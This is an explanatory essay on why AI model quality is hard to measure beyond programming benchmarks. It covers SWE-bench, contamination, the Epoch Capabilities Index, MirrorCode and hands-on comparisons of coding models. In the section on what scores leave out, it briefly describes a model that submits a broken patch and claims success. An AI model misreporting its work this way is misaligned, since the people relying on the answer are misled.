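# Why AI model quality is hard to measure beyond programming benchmarks

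## Benchmarks, and why programming became the main test

A benchmark for AI models is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Most public interest is in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They take in text and produce text, and the same model may draft a letter, answer a medical question and write a computer program. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the field's problems, adds that a benchmark works as one because a community of researchers has agreed to use it. Developers like benchmarks because they are cheap and quick enough to run repeatedly while a model is still in training.

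AI developers now emphasize programming scores most. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared it with its rivals on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair. Fable 5 scored 80.3%, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 scored 58.6% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.2%. SWE-Bench Pro builds on an older benchmark, and examining that benchmark is the easiest way to understand these scores.

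### How SWE-bench scores a solution

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and maintain it together. Users report bugs or request features by opening an "issue". Someone then proposes a set of changes, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

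One of them concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue reports that Django's username check accepts names that end with a line break. The model gets the text of the issue and the whole codebase from before the fix, and it has to return a patch, which is a file listing the lines to add and remove. The human fix changed the last characters of a search pattern. Most tasks need larger changes. The average human fix touches about 33 lines, and the average codebase has 438,000.

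A program grades the patch by applying it and running two sets of tests that the model never sees. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. For example, one might submit a username ending in a line break and check that the code rejects it. The "pass-to-pass" tests, or regression tests, passed before the fix and must still pass after it. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both sets passes, and the score is the share of tasks resolved. A patch that fixes the issue but fails a single regression test therefore scores zero. Patches that pass every test count the same, even if one is so badly written that no maintainer would accept it.

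In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. That score depended partly on a keyword-search program that chose which files the model read. When Jimenez and colleagues instead gave Claude 2 the files that the human fix had edited, it resolved 4.8%. The software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions while it works is called its *harness*. Modern harnesses let a model search the code, run commands and try again after an error. *SWE-Chain* (2026), for example, tested eight models in three harnesses, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode.

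In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard version. *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top score on it reached 79.2% by December 2025 and 97% by September 2026. This is *saturation*, which occurs when leading models score so high, or so alike, that a benchmark no longer separates them. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so few tasks are left to distinguish it from a better model.

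A high score can also come from *contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) likens it to showing students the questions and answers before the exam. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of the human fix for the Django task when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, after an audit that also found faults in the tests.

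### Why programming became the main yardstick

Programming did not lead from the start. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, went through the announcements of 139 models released in 2025. Of the fifteen most popular benchmarks, ten tested mathematics at least in part and three tested coding. SWE-bench Verified came seventh overall, and fourth among models whose developers keep them closed. Since then the habit of reporting programming scores has settled in. Hamblin and colleagues looked at 39 releases from six large developers between October 2025 and October 2026 and found Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, in 34 of them and SWE-Bench Pro in 20. (They counted only coding benchmarks, so their survey can't show how far mathematics has fallen behind, if it has.)

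Mathematics and programming have something in common that explains most of this. Both are full of *verifiable tasks*, meaning tasks whose result a program can check. Lydia Chilton, a computer scientist at Columbia University, put the point simply in Communications of the ACM's *How Do You Measure AI?*: you can run the code and see whether it did the right thing. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives a fuller account. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to check:

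- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check tracks the real quality closely;
- it is easy to rank solutions by how good they are.

Wei observes that almost every popular benchmark of the past ten years has the first four. Code has them only once somebody has written good tests, because reading a stranger's program for errors is slow. SWE-bench could use tests that contributors to those 12 projects had already written for their own purposes. Nobody has written equivalent tests for essays, and Wei notes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

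A check that is easy to run is useful for training as well as for grading. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earned a reward. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes how researchers use successful compilation and passing tests as the reward. In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that for this kind of practice the model must be able to start afresh, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. Coding tasks with tests meet all three conditions. Karpathy expects models to improve fastest on such tasks and to lag on creative and strategic ones.

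Wei goes further and proposes a "verifier's law" that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Benchmark results fit this law, but they are weaker evidence for it than they seem. If nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check, there are few hard-to-check ones to compare them with. Test suites are also an imperfect training signal. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that a pass/fail reward treats careful and lucky debugging alike. They had the model compare its own attempts and added the result to the reward, which improved its scores.

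AI developers also have a strong financial reason to advertise programming scores. Businesses spent $34 billion on AI coding in 2026, according to Rojas (2026). Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code became generally available in May 2025, and by February 2026 its revenue was running at more than $2.5 billion a year, according to a company announcement that Willison (2026) quotes. Amplifying's *Claude Code*, citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports that business users without Claude Code spent under $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026, while the top 5% of those with it spent about 20 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the gap between typical users because it sets the biggest spenders against an average.

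### What a programming score leaves out

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. A pass rate on bug fixes, for example, has doubtful construct validity as a measure of "software engineering", because engineers also work out what the customer needs, design systems and review each other's code. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about nine benchmarks from the launch reports of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. It concludes that a score is evidence about the kind of task in the test and not about engineering at large, though it doesn't call any of the nine invalid. The problem extends beyond code. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found very few rigorous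 ones.

A pass rate covers only part of programming, and even less of what people want from a model in general. The obvious gap is writing. Chilton gives the example of a cold email, where a model can produce one that looks like a good one, but the sender wants to know whether anybody replied.

Another such quality is judgement under vague instructions, which SWE-bench Verified leaves out on purpose. Reviewers removed tasks with unclear descriptions because a test can't fairly grade a guess about what someone meant. At work, though, deciding what to build is often the hard part. Hamblin and colleagues tried to measure this judgement by asking models to find and repair flaws in 58 real design proposals, using flaws that expert reviewers had already found. The best model scored 0.447 out of 1, far below 97%. Some of the gap is probably due to the scoring, which gives no credit for a sound objection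 that the original reviewers didn't raise.

SWE-bench also does not measure a model's honesty about what it does not know. A model scores zero whether it reports that it could not find the bug or submits a broken patch and claims success, but these outcomes are very different for the person relying on the answer.

Fit with a user's way of working is harder to define, but a medical example illustrates it. *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* (Reiter, 2026) discusses a randomised study in which members of the public acted out medical scenarios and asked a chatbot for help. All three models did much better when the researchers gave them the scenario directly than when people had to describe it in their own words. People who used GPT-4o named a relevant condition about half the time, while a control group that could use a search engine but not a chatbot did somewhat better.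 The models are old and the rates have surely changed. A fixed list of medical questions would have missed the problem, because the models had the knowledge but the conversations failed.

Measuring reliability over long tasks requires a test in which mistakes can accumulate. SWE-bench starts every task from code that humans wrote. In *SWE-Chain*, a model upgrades a software package through successive releases, starting each upgrade from the code it produced in the previous one, so an early mistake remains in the code during later upgrades.

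Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who works on AI for patients, thinks the field neglects qualities like emotional tact because they are hard to score. Reiter's *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* starts with GPT-4.5, an early 2025 OpenAI model that handled emotional matters more tactfully than its predecessors. A journalist had suggested to Reiter that people consider such abilities less important because no standard benchmark covers them. Reiter finds this circular, because few people care about benchmarks for emotional tact, which makes tact seem unimportant, so even fewer want to build them. Reiter had tried to get support for building one and failed. Developers instead tune their models to mathematics and science questions that few users ask. Reiter makes an exception for software, since people do use models to write it, though SWE-bench covers only limited aspects of the job.

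Reiter's evidence is mostly personal experience, and some evidence points the other way. Baack and colleagues found that developers in 2025 quickly adopted new benchmarks for how well answers suit people's preferences in fields such as health. But Wei and Karpathy describe a mechanism that makes the worry more serious than a matter of fashion. If a check is also used as a training signal, models are neither measured on an ability that has no check nor given practice at it.

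When no program can check a piece of work, a grader can mark it against a *rubric*, a list of criteria. The rubric in the coding benchmark FrontierCode, for example, includes whether a change follows the project's conventions. The grader may be an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades the output of other models. SWE-Atlas uses one to mark answers to questions about a codebase. People can also make a *pairwise comparison*, in which they judge which of two answers to the same request is better. The website Chatbot Arena collects these votes from its users and uses them to rank models with the Elo system from chess.

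The three main proposals for measuring model quality are to combine many benchmarks into a single index, to judge models by using them, and to test them on real work graded by experts. Their supporters disagree about whether a benchmark score means what it appears to mean, whether skill at programming predicts quality elsewhere, whether users can tell which model is better, and whether anyone can reliably grade work that has no answer key.

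## The case that benchmark scores still track general ability

The most developed case for keeping benchmarks comes from Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks and combines other people's into an index. Greg Burnham leads its benchmarking team, and Tom Adamczewski is an engineer who develops new benchmarks. On the group's podcast, a colleague asked them whether AI benchmarks are "doomed", since models now saturate most of them within months.

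Burnham replies that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". If a team spends four months writing tasks and a new model solves all of them on the day the benchmark comes out, people who had only a vague sense that models were improving now know one specific thing that models can do. This is a fair point about the progress of AI as a whole, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two models that both score 97%. The field needs a steady supply of harder tests to distinguish such models.

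Burnham thinks you can make a new benchmark from any task that you want an AI system to do today and that it still fails after you have spent half a day trying to get it to succeed. A careful benchmark can also take a while to saturate. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, dates from the end of 2023. Its makers had experts try each other's questions to confirm that physicists struggled with the chemistry. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It saturated some mathematics benchmarks at once, but Burnham estimates that GPQA was not saturated until the winter of 2025.

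Harder tests cost more, and the podcast's host spoke of spending millions of dollars on a benchmark that might last a year or two. Adamczewski answers that the benefits are growing too, because knowing what a system can do matters more when the system is powerful. A team with the only unsaturated benchmark would have something very valuable. Burnham suggests comparing the cost of benchmarks with the revenue of AI companies. AI also speeds up building benchmarks, perhaps twofold, though Adamczewski gave that figure only when pressed. Neither he nor Burnham thinks current models are very good at choosing which tasks to include.

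This argument works best for tasks where someone can tell success from failure. Burnham admits that the field has had few benchmarks outside mathematics, science and coding, and he finds existing creative writing benchmarks rather shallow.

### How far a score reaches

Burnham and Adamczewski disagree somewhat about how informative benchmarks still are. Burnham calls the present "a golden age of benchmarking" because models can do much more than they used to, so there is more to learn about them. In Burnham's view, the total information from benchmarks is growing, even if they answer a smaller share of people's questions. Adamczewski worries more about that shrinking share and expects benchmarks to survive mainly because people will always want a quick way to compare new models with old ones.

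They also disagree about what they call the "benchmark-reality gap". Burnham thinks a score supports a narrow prediction, which is reliable unless the developer trained the model on the test. For example, a model that does well on GPQA will do well on other self-contained science questions of the same kind, but GPQA was never meant to measure whether the model makes a working chemist more productive. Adamczewski accepts this but points out that nobody can say exactly how similar a task has to be before the prediction covers it.

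Adamczewski is among those who, if told in 2020 that AI would answer GPQA-style questions, would have expected much larger effects on the economy than had appeared by the time models scored 50%. Adamczewski concludes that the complexity of long, real-world work may be inherently difficult to capture in a benchmark. Burnham replies that the effects have been large, since investors have put huge sums into AI and consumers now pay for it. In Burnham's view, the scores therefore reflected something real, even if people misjudged what form the effects would take and when they would appear.

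Burnham's narrow reading is easy to defend, but it leaves out much of what people want from a score. Someone who reads that a model leads on SWE-Bench Pro usually wants to know whether it is better overall, and a prediction about similar bug fixes doesn't tell them that. Drawing a general conclusion from narrow scores requires evidence that different benchmarks measure something in common.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

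The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a *composite index*, a single number computed from a model's scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The index needs such a method because different models are tested on different benchmarks, and a plain average would put a model tested only on easy ones at the top.

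Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the original version. Each model *m* has an ability, C. Each benchmark *b* has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. A formula links them to the score that the model should get:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped. It stays near 0% when the benchmark is far too hard for the model, passes through 50% where ability equals difficulty, and flattens out towards 100% when the benchmark is far too easy. The slope controls how fast the curve climbs. It is steep when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

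In this invented example, an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 140, a hard one has a difficulty of 160, and both have a slope of 0.1.

| Model's ability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 73% | 27% |
| 160 | 88% | 50% |
| 170 | 95% | 73% |
| 180 | 98% | 88% |

For the first model, the easy benchmark gives 0.1 × (150 − 140) = 1, and σ(1) is 73%. The last two models are 3 percentage points apart on the easy benchmark, which is nearly saturated, but 15 points apart on the hard one.

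Nobody knows the abilities and difficulties beforehand, so a program has to infer them from the scores. Suppose one model scored 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. Given the slopes, the hard test must be 20 points harder. If a second model took only the hard test and scored 27%, its ability must be 10 points below the first model's, and the program can predict that it would score 73% on the easy test. This is how the index compares models that have no test in common.

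The real calculation also has to estimate the slopes, using incomplete data. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the actual ones. Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks on a common scale. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% on a mock version of a competition for strong high-school students. GPT-5 scored 87% on the mock competition and 25% on the harder FrontierMath.

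The formula uses only the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty would not change its predictions. Epoch AI therefore had to fix the scale by hand, and it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score is meaningful only in comparison with another, and a model at 150 is not "15% better" than one at 130.

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, up from GPT-6 Astra's previous high of 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI refits all the scores when new results arrive, so the scores of old models can shift. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had earlier put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By late October, Fable 5.1 stood at 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI estimates that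 the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so GPT-6 Astra's 3-point shift equals more than two months of progress.

In November 2026 Epoch AI also changed the statistical method behind its index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new method, which gives better-justified ranges for each score and a probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues report that the change moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. They put the chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%, but only 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5. The index can therefore distinguish some leading models much more clearly than others.

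The logistic curve never reaches 100%, so no finite ability matches a perfect score, and whoever fits the curve has to replace that score with a slightly lower number. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on which number they choose.

### Whether one number is enough

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully captures what a model can do. They tried using one first, as the simplest approach, to see whether it would be informative. A single score can be informative only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

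The best evidence that benchmark scores track a general ability comes from Epoch AI, which compared how 15 benchmarks rank models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as another coding test would.

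The figures probably make the index look better than it is, though, because "models separated by years differ on almost any task", as Epoch AI itself says. One of the benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two correctly. A person choosing a model today is comparing models released within a few months of each other, and the correlation among those is likely to be lower. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common.

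Ho and colleagues tested the single number in two other ways. They first used it to predict the individual scores that went into it. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The misses had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse, and on GeoBench, a test that involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. This suggests that different companies train for different things. (Whether the misses amount to a second kind of ability is a question for the later discussion of programming skill.)

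They then compared the index with "time horizons", a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). The median for single benchmarks was 62%, and SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average each time. This is a good reason to combine benchmarks instead of trusting the best-known coding score. It is weaker evidence about real use, since time horizons come from another set of test tasks and both measures rise with every generation of models.

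None of these checks measures the qualities that a programming score leaves out. The benchmarks in the correlation study covered mathematics, coding, reasoning and a mix of other tasks. A high correlation among them can't show that models would rank the same way on replying tactfully or writing a well-judged letter.

### MirrorCode, a test with adjustable difficulty

The index can separate the leading models only while some of its benchmarks are still hard for them. To address this, Adamczewski looks for a kind of task that can grow almost without limit. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. It gets the documentation and a working copy that it can run on any input but can't read. Its own version has to behave exactly like the original.

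The designers make the test harder by picking a bigger program. The smallest candidates have tens of lines of code, while something like the core of the Linux operating system has tens of millions. Adamczewski expected the benchmark to be very hard, but models saturated many of the early tasks while it was still in development. Models could rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines that converts Markdown text into web pages, a job that Adamczewski guesses would take a good engineer several weeks without AI. On programs of around 100,000 lines, the best models made substantial progress but did not finish.

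The released version of MirrorCode has 25 programs, from Unix utilities to tools for cryptography and bioinformatics. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported at the launch in June that Claude Opus 4.7 led, solving 56% of them. Anthropic has released stronger models since then, so a current one would probably do better. Many programming benchmarks limit a model to between $1 and $10 per task, but a single run on one of the largest programs here cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days, and few outsiders can afford to repeat that. With only 25 programs, each is worth 4 percentage points, so a small gap between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

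A reader of the newsletter objected that most of the MirrorCode programs break down into standard functions that a model has seen many times in its training data, so the task suits language models unusually well. Adamczewski would accept part of this. MirrorCode is meant to test whether AI can build any software from a precise specification. But that precision also lets a designer raise the difficulty by choosing a program ten times as long and still check every output automatically, and there is no obvious way to do the same for a condolence letter.

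### Why flawed benchmarks have driven progress

Benchmarks had serious defects long before chatbots, but AI researchers still made progress by competing on them. Computer scientist Moritz Hardt tries to explain why in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He accepts nearly all the usual criticisms and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked test data away, but they put it on the internet and spent years competing on the same images.

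Hardt's explanation does depend on rankings holding up better than scores. The main evidence comes from ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind the advances in image recognition in the 2010s. A system's accuracy on ImageNet did not carry over to other datasets, even similar ones, but the order of the systems mostly did. Researchers built a dataset named ImageNot from noisy web material, making it as unlike ImageNet as possible apart from its size. They trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs finished in the same order. Stable rankings were enough for progress because a researcher choosing between two designs only needs to know which is better, and that can still be clear when every design's score is too high.

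Hardt says that this does not carry over to language models, so it would not support Epoch AI's case. The ImageNet systems all learned from the same training data, whereas language models learn from whatever their developers collected, so one may beat another because its training happened to include more material like the test. Combining many tasks into one ranking creates a second problem, known from voting theory. The more varied the tasks, the more the ranking depends on things that should be irrelevant, and adding a few weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order at the top. Epoch AI's index combines scores with a statistical model instead of counting votes, but it also estimates all the scores together, so adding a model can change the others' scores.

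Hardt thinks the first problem can be fixed by giving every model the same practice before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It compared model rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings disagreed at first, but agreed much better after each model had practised by reinforcement learning, without any extra training data. This suggests that models do have a stable order, at least on closely related tests. However, the fix requires retraining every model, which outsiders usually can't do with the leading closed ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can still be fixed.

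### Does a 10-point gain always mean the same thing?

Epoch AI says its scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that nothing in the data supports this. Nobody has found a unit of ability that, like a degree Celsius, is the same size everywhere on the scale. The logistic curve supplies one by assumption.

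In the invented table, a model gains 10 points of ability when its score on the hard benchmark rises from 27% to 50%, and another 10 when it rises from 73% to 88%. On the easy benchmark, a rise from 95% to 98% is also worth 10 points. These steps are equal because of the formula. Lewis points out that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well and would space the models differently. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the data would determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

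The objection weakens claims about the speed of progress more than claims about which model is better. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Lewis suggests that some of this apparent acceleration might come from the tests, because many new benchmarks came out at about the same time and most of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. By Lewis's calculation, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about one and a half times as steep as older ones. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation "far from conclusive".

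For someone choosing a model, the order matters most, and Lewis agrees that the objection leaves it mostly intact. Replacing the ECI scores with plain ranks gives almost the same picture, with a correlation of about 0.97. Readers can also avoid the abstract units by converting an index value back into the score it predicts on a particular benchmark. Someone who knows what FrontierMath problems look like can make sense of a rise from 25% to 50% without believing in a unit of general ability. The objection is correct about the distances, but the index can be useful for comparing models without exact distances. Its main difficulty is with models so close together that even their order is in doubt.

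### Who chooses what goes in

An index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. If Epoch AI added several hard coding benchmarks, a model that was especially good at code would rise, partly because of that selection. Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Those criteria are reasonable, but choosing widely used benchmarks also reproduces the field's habits, including the shortage of tests for emotional tact that Reiter complains about.

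Epoch AI says the index now covers 41 benchmarks and its code is public, so the selection is easy to inspect. Google DeepMind paid for the original paper and some of its staff helped write it, but Epoch AI has full rights over the index. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a paper from outside Epoch AI, rebuilt the model and split the single scale into four, including one for work as an agent and one for older question-and-answer tests.

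Developers can also influence the result by publishing only their good scores. To limit this, Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad scores. These steps don't correct for developers training towards particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that the index may overrate some models as a result. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, seem to train towards benchmarks more aggressively.

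Publishing the code doesn't fix the gaps in Epoch AI's method. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field, so a model that was excellent at writing and ordinary at everything else would look ordinary. The index also excludes rankings based on the votes of people who have used and compared the models, such as Chatbot Arena's, because its formula needs scores between 0% and 100%.

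## The case for judging a model by using it

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, both meant mainly for coding agents, which are programs that let a model work through a task by itself. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped train open language models, compared the two in *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026), an essay for the newsletter Interconnects. Lambert barely looked at the scores and learned more from giving both models ordinary work for a few days. Opus 4.6 did slightly better on search tests and GPT-5.3-Codex used far fewer tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), but neither difference would have convinced Lambert that one model was much better.

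Claude and Codex differed most clearly on chores such as "clean up this branch and push the PR", which means tidying a set of changes and submitting it as a pull request. Claude generally understood what the changes were for and got this right. Codex could skip files or put things in odd places, so Lambert had to write more detailed instructions and felt a need to "babysit" it. Both models sometimes ignored an instruction when Lambert queued up several. SWE-bench grades only the finished patch, so it would not measure much of this.

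Lambert also thought Codex was slightly better at finding and fixing bugs, but based much of that on other people's reports. Some of Lambert's most trusted friends strongly prefer Codex, but Lambert never got the same advantage from it. Experienced people who tried the same two models may each be right about which is better for their own work, so someone choosing between them has to know whose work is most like theirs. Lambert would recommend Claude to people with little or no software experience, and thinks Codex's edge could matter more as users get better at supervising agents.

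Trying a model also means trying its harness. Claude Code had a bug at the time that could freeze the terminal when the model handed parts of a job to copies of itself. The bug is a fair criticism of Claude Code, but it isn't evidence about the quality of Opus 4.6.

### Why Lambert stopped relying on scores

Lambert thinks benchmarks used to be more informative. Between 2023 and 2025, models were gaining basic abilities such as using tools and reasoning at length, and people could feel a jump in scores when they used a chatbot. Lambert's main example of the change is Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its release in November 2025 convinced many commentators that Google was back in the lead, but in Lambert's view, the model had effectively no impact on the most advanced coding agents about two months later. Claude 4, released in May 2025, was the opposite, with small gains in scores and large gains in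 practice.

The Gemini example is weaker evidence than it seems. An excellent model can still have few users, because people choose a coding agent partly based on its price, its interface and which tools they already know.

Small gaps between scores can also be random, because a model gives different answers each time it takes a test. Lambert's course lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* reports that when the developers of the open model Olmo 3 ran benchmarks three times on each of 14 models, the standard deviation was about 1.5 points on GPQA and 0.2 on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Lambert's rule of thumb is that a one-point gap between two companies' announced scores is noise. Lambert still supports measurement, and recommends running your own evaluations for decisions that matter.

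In the Interconnects review *GPT 5.4 is a big step for Codex*, Lambert found that OpenAI's model did exactly what it was told, while Claude was good at working out what Lambert meant. Lambert expects newcomers to prefer Claude and people who direct many agents at once to prefer GPT 5.4. A benchmark could test either quality, but repeating the tests wouldn't rank the models overall, because someone would still have to decide which quality deserves more points.

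Lambert (2026) says in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that the tasks the industry cares about change every 12 to 18 months, and that measurement improves the longer they stay the same. Training methods were changing quickly in April 2026, and Lambert's confidence in benchmarks was at a "relative minimum". If Lambert is right, some of the distrust of benchmarks could be temporary.

### The benchmarker's dilemma

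By October, Lambert was more sympathetic to the people who build composite indices. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, had just released the fifth version of its Intelligence Index. The index combines nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55.

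*Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) describes the problem facing builders of such an index. They need a single number because people want something easy to quote and compare, but every way of combining scores loses something. The number also has to match users' impressions and scientific analysis, and it shouldn't be out of date in three months. Lambert calls the existing indices "incredibly useful for the community and massively flawed", and thinks the field should phase them out soon, though it will take a long time.

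Lambert finds the new ranking reasonable overall but sees GPT 6.1 Terra's placement above Claude Fable 5.1 as a sign of a problem with it. This argument depends on trusting experience with the models over the index when the two disagree. That is sensible if many people who do different kinds of work report the same thing, but much less so if the evidence is one person's preference.

Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or answers, which makes it harder for developers to train for them. Lambert thinks the change is defensible but would prefer open tests, because outsiders can't check private benchmarks for the errors they often find in public ones. Lambert also says that Anthropic and OpenAI stopped caring much about these indices months or even years ago. They focus mostly on their own internal uses, such as automating AI research, and on what their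 biggest customers need.

The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good test of Lambert's view. It scored above GPT-6 Astra on the previous version of the index, but when Lambert asked people online for their impressions, the replies were mixed. Florian Brand, who works on evaluations and discussed the model with Lambert on a podcast, suggested that the index used fairly short tasks with a clear goal, while Kimi was weaker when it had to explore. Two days later the new version of the index came out and put Kimi at 46, 11 points behind GPT-6 Astra. Users' impressions had picked up a weakness that the old index missed. But the new index picked it up too, which supports Burnham's view that the remedy for a poor benchmark is a better one. (Lambert and Brand already knew that a new version was coming, so their doubts may not have been entirely independent of it.)

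Impressions gathered online call for caution. In the same conversation, Brand says that paid posts have obviously inflated some recent launches, including some by American companies, and that not all of those posts are labeled as advertising.

### Saving the tasks that models fail

Working with a model doesn't always show whether it is better. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes finding this out by accident. He used a preview of Opus 4.5 for two days to rework sqlite-utils, a tool for handling databases. The model did most of the work on changes that added about 2,000 lines and removed about 1,200. When the preview ended with some of the job unfinished, he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and carried on at the same pace.

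Both models could probably do the job, so it couldn't show which was better, just as a saturated benchmark can't. Willison didn't conclude that they were equally good. He would like developers to announce each new model with prompts that their previous model failed and the new one gets right. Users would learn more from these examples than from a gain of a few percentage points, although a developer would pick the most flattering ones.

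Users can also collect such examples themselves. Willison (2024) quotes a suggestion from Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School that people and organisations keep an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can almost do. Mollick's example in 2024 was writing a satisfying mystery for the reader to solve. Whenever a new model comes out, the list's owner tries every task again. Willison admits that he let such a list run down because models solved the tasks one by one and he didn't replace them.

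In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, the programmer Edward Yang (ezyang) turns the list into tests a computer can run. Yang considers adding a task from everyday programming only if a leading model has failed it. Such a task is about the right difficulty, because Yang expected a model to manage it and a good one didn't. Yang then writes a program to check the answer, using the failed attempt as an example of what it should reject. After that, testing a new model costs a few dollars.

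In one of these tasks, the model gets the source code of a tool that turns recordings of terminal sessions into animated images, and must write a version that produces plain text. The hard part is deciding when one frame ends and the next begins. The model succeeded after Yang explained how the original tool grouped its frames, but Yang left that explanation out of the prompt because a good model should work it out from the code. If models start to pass, Yang can make the task harder by withholding the source code.

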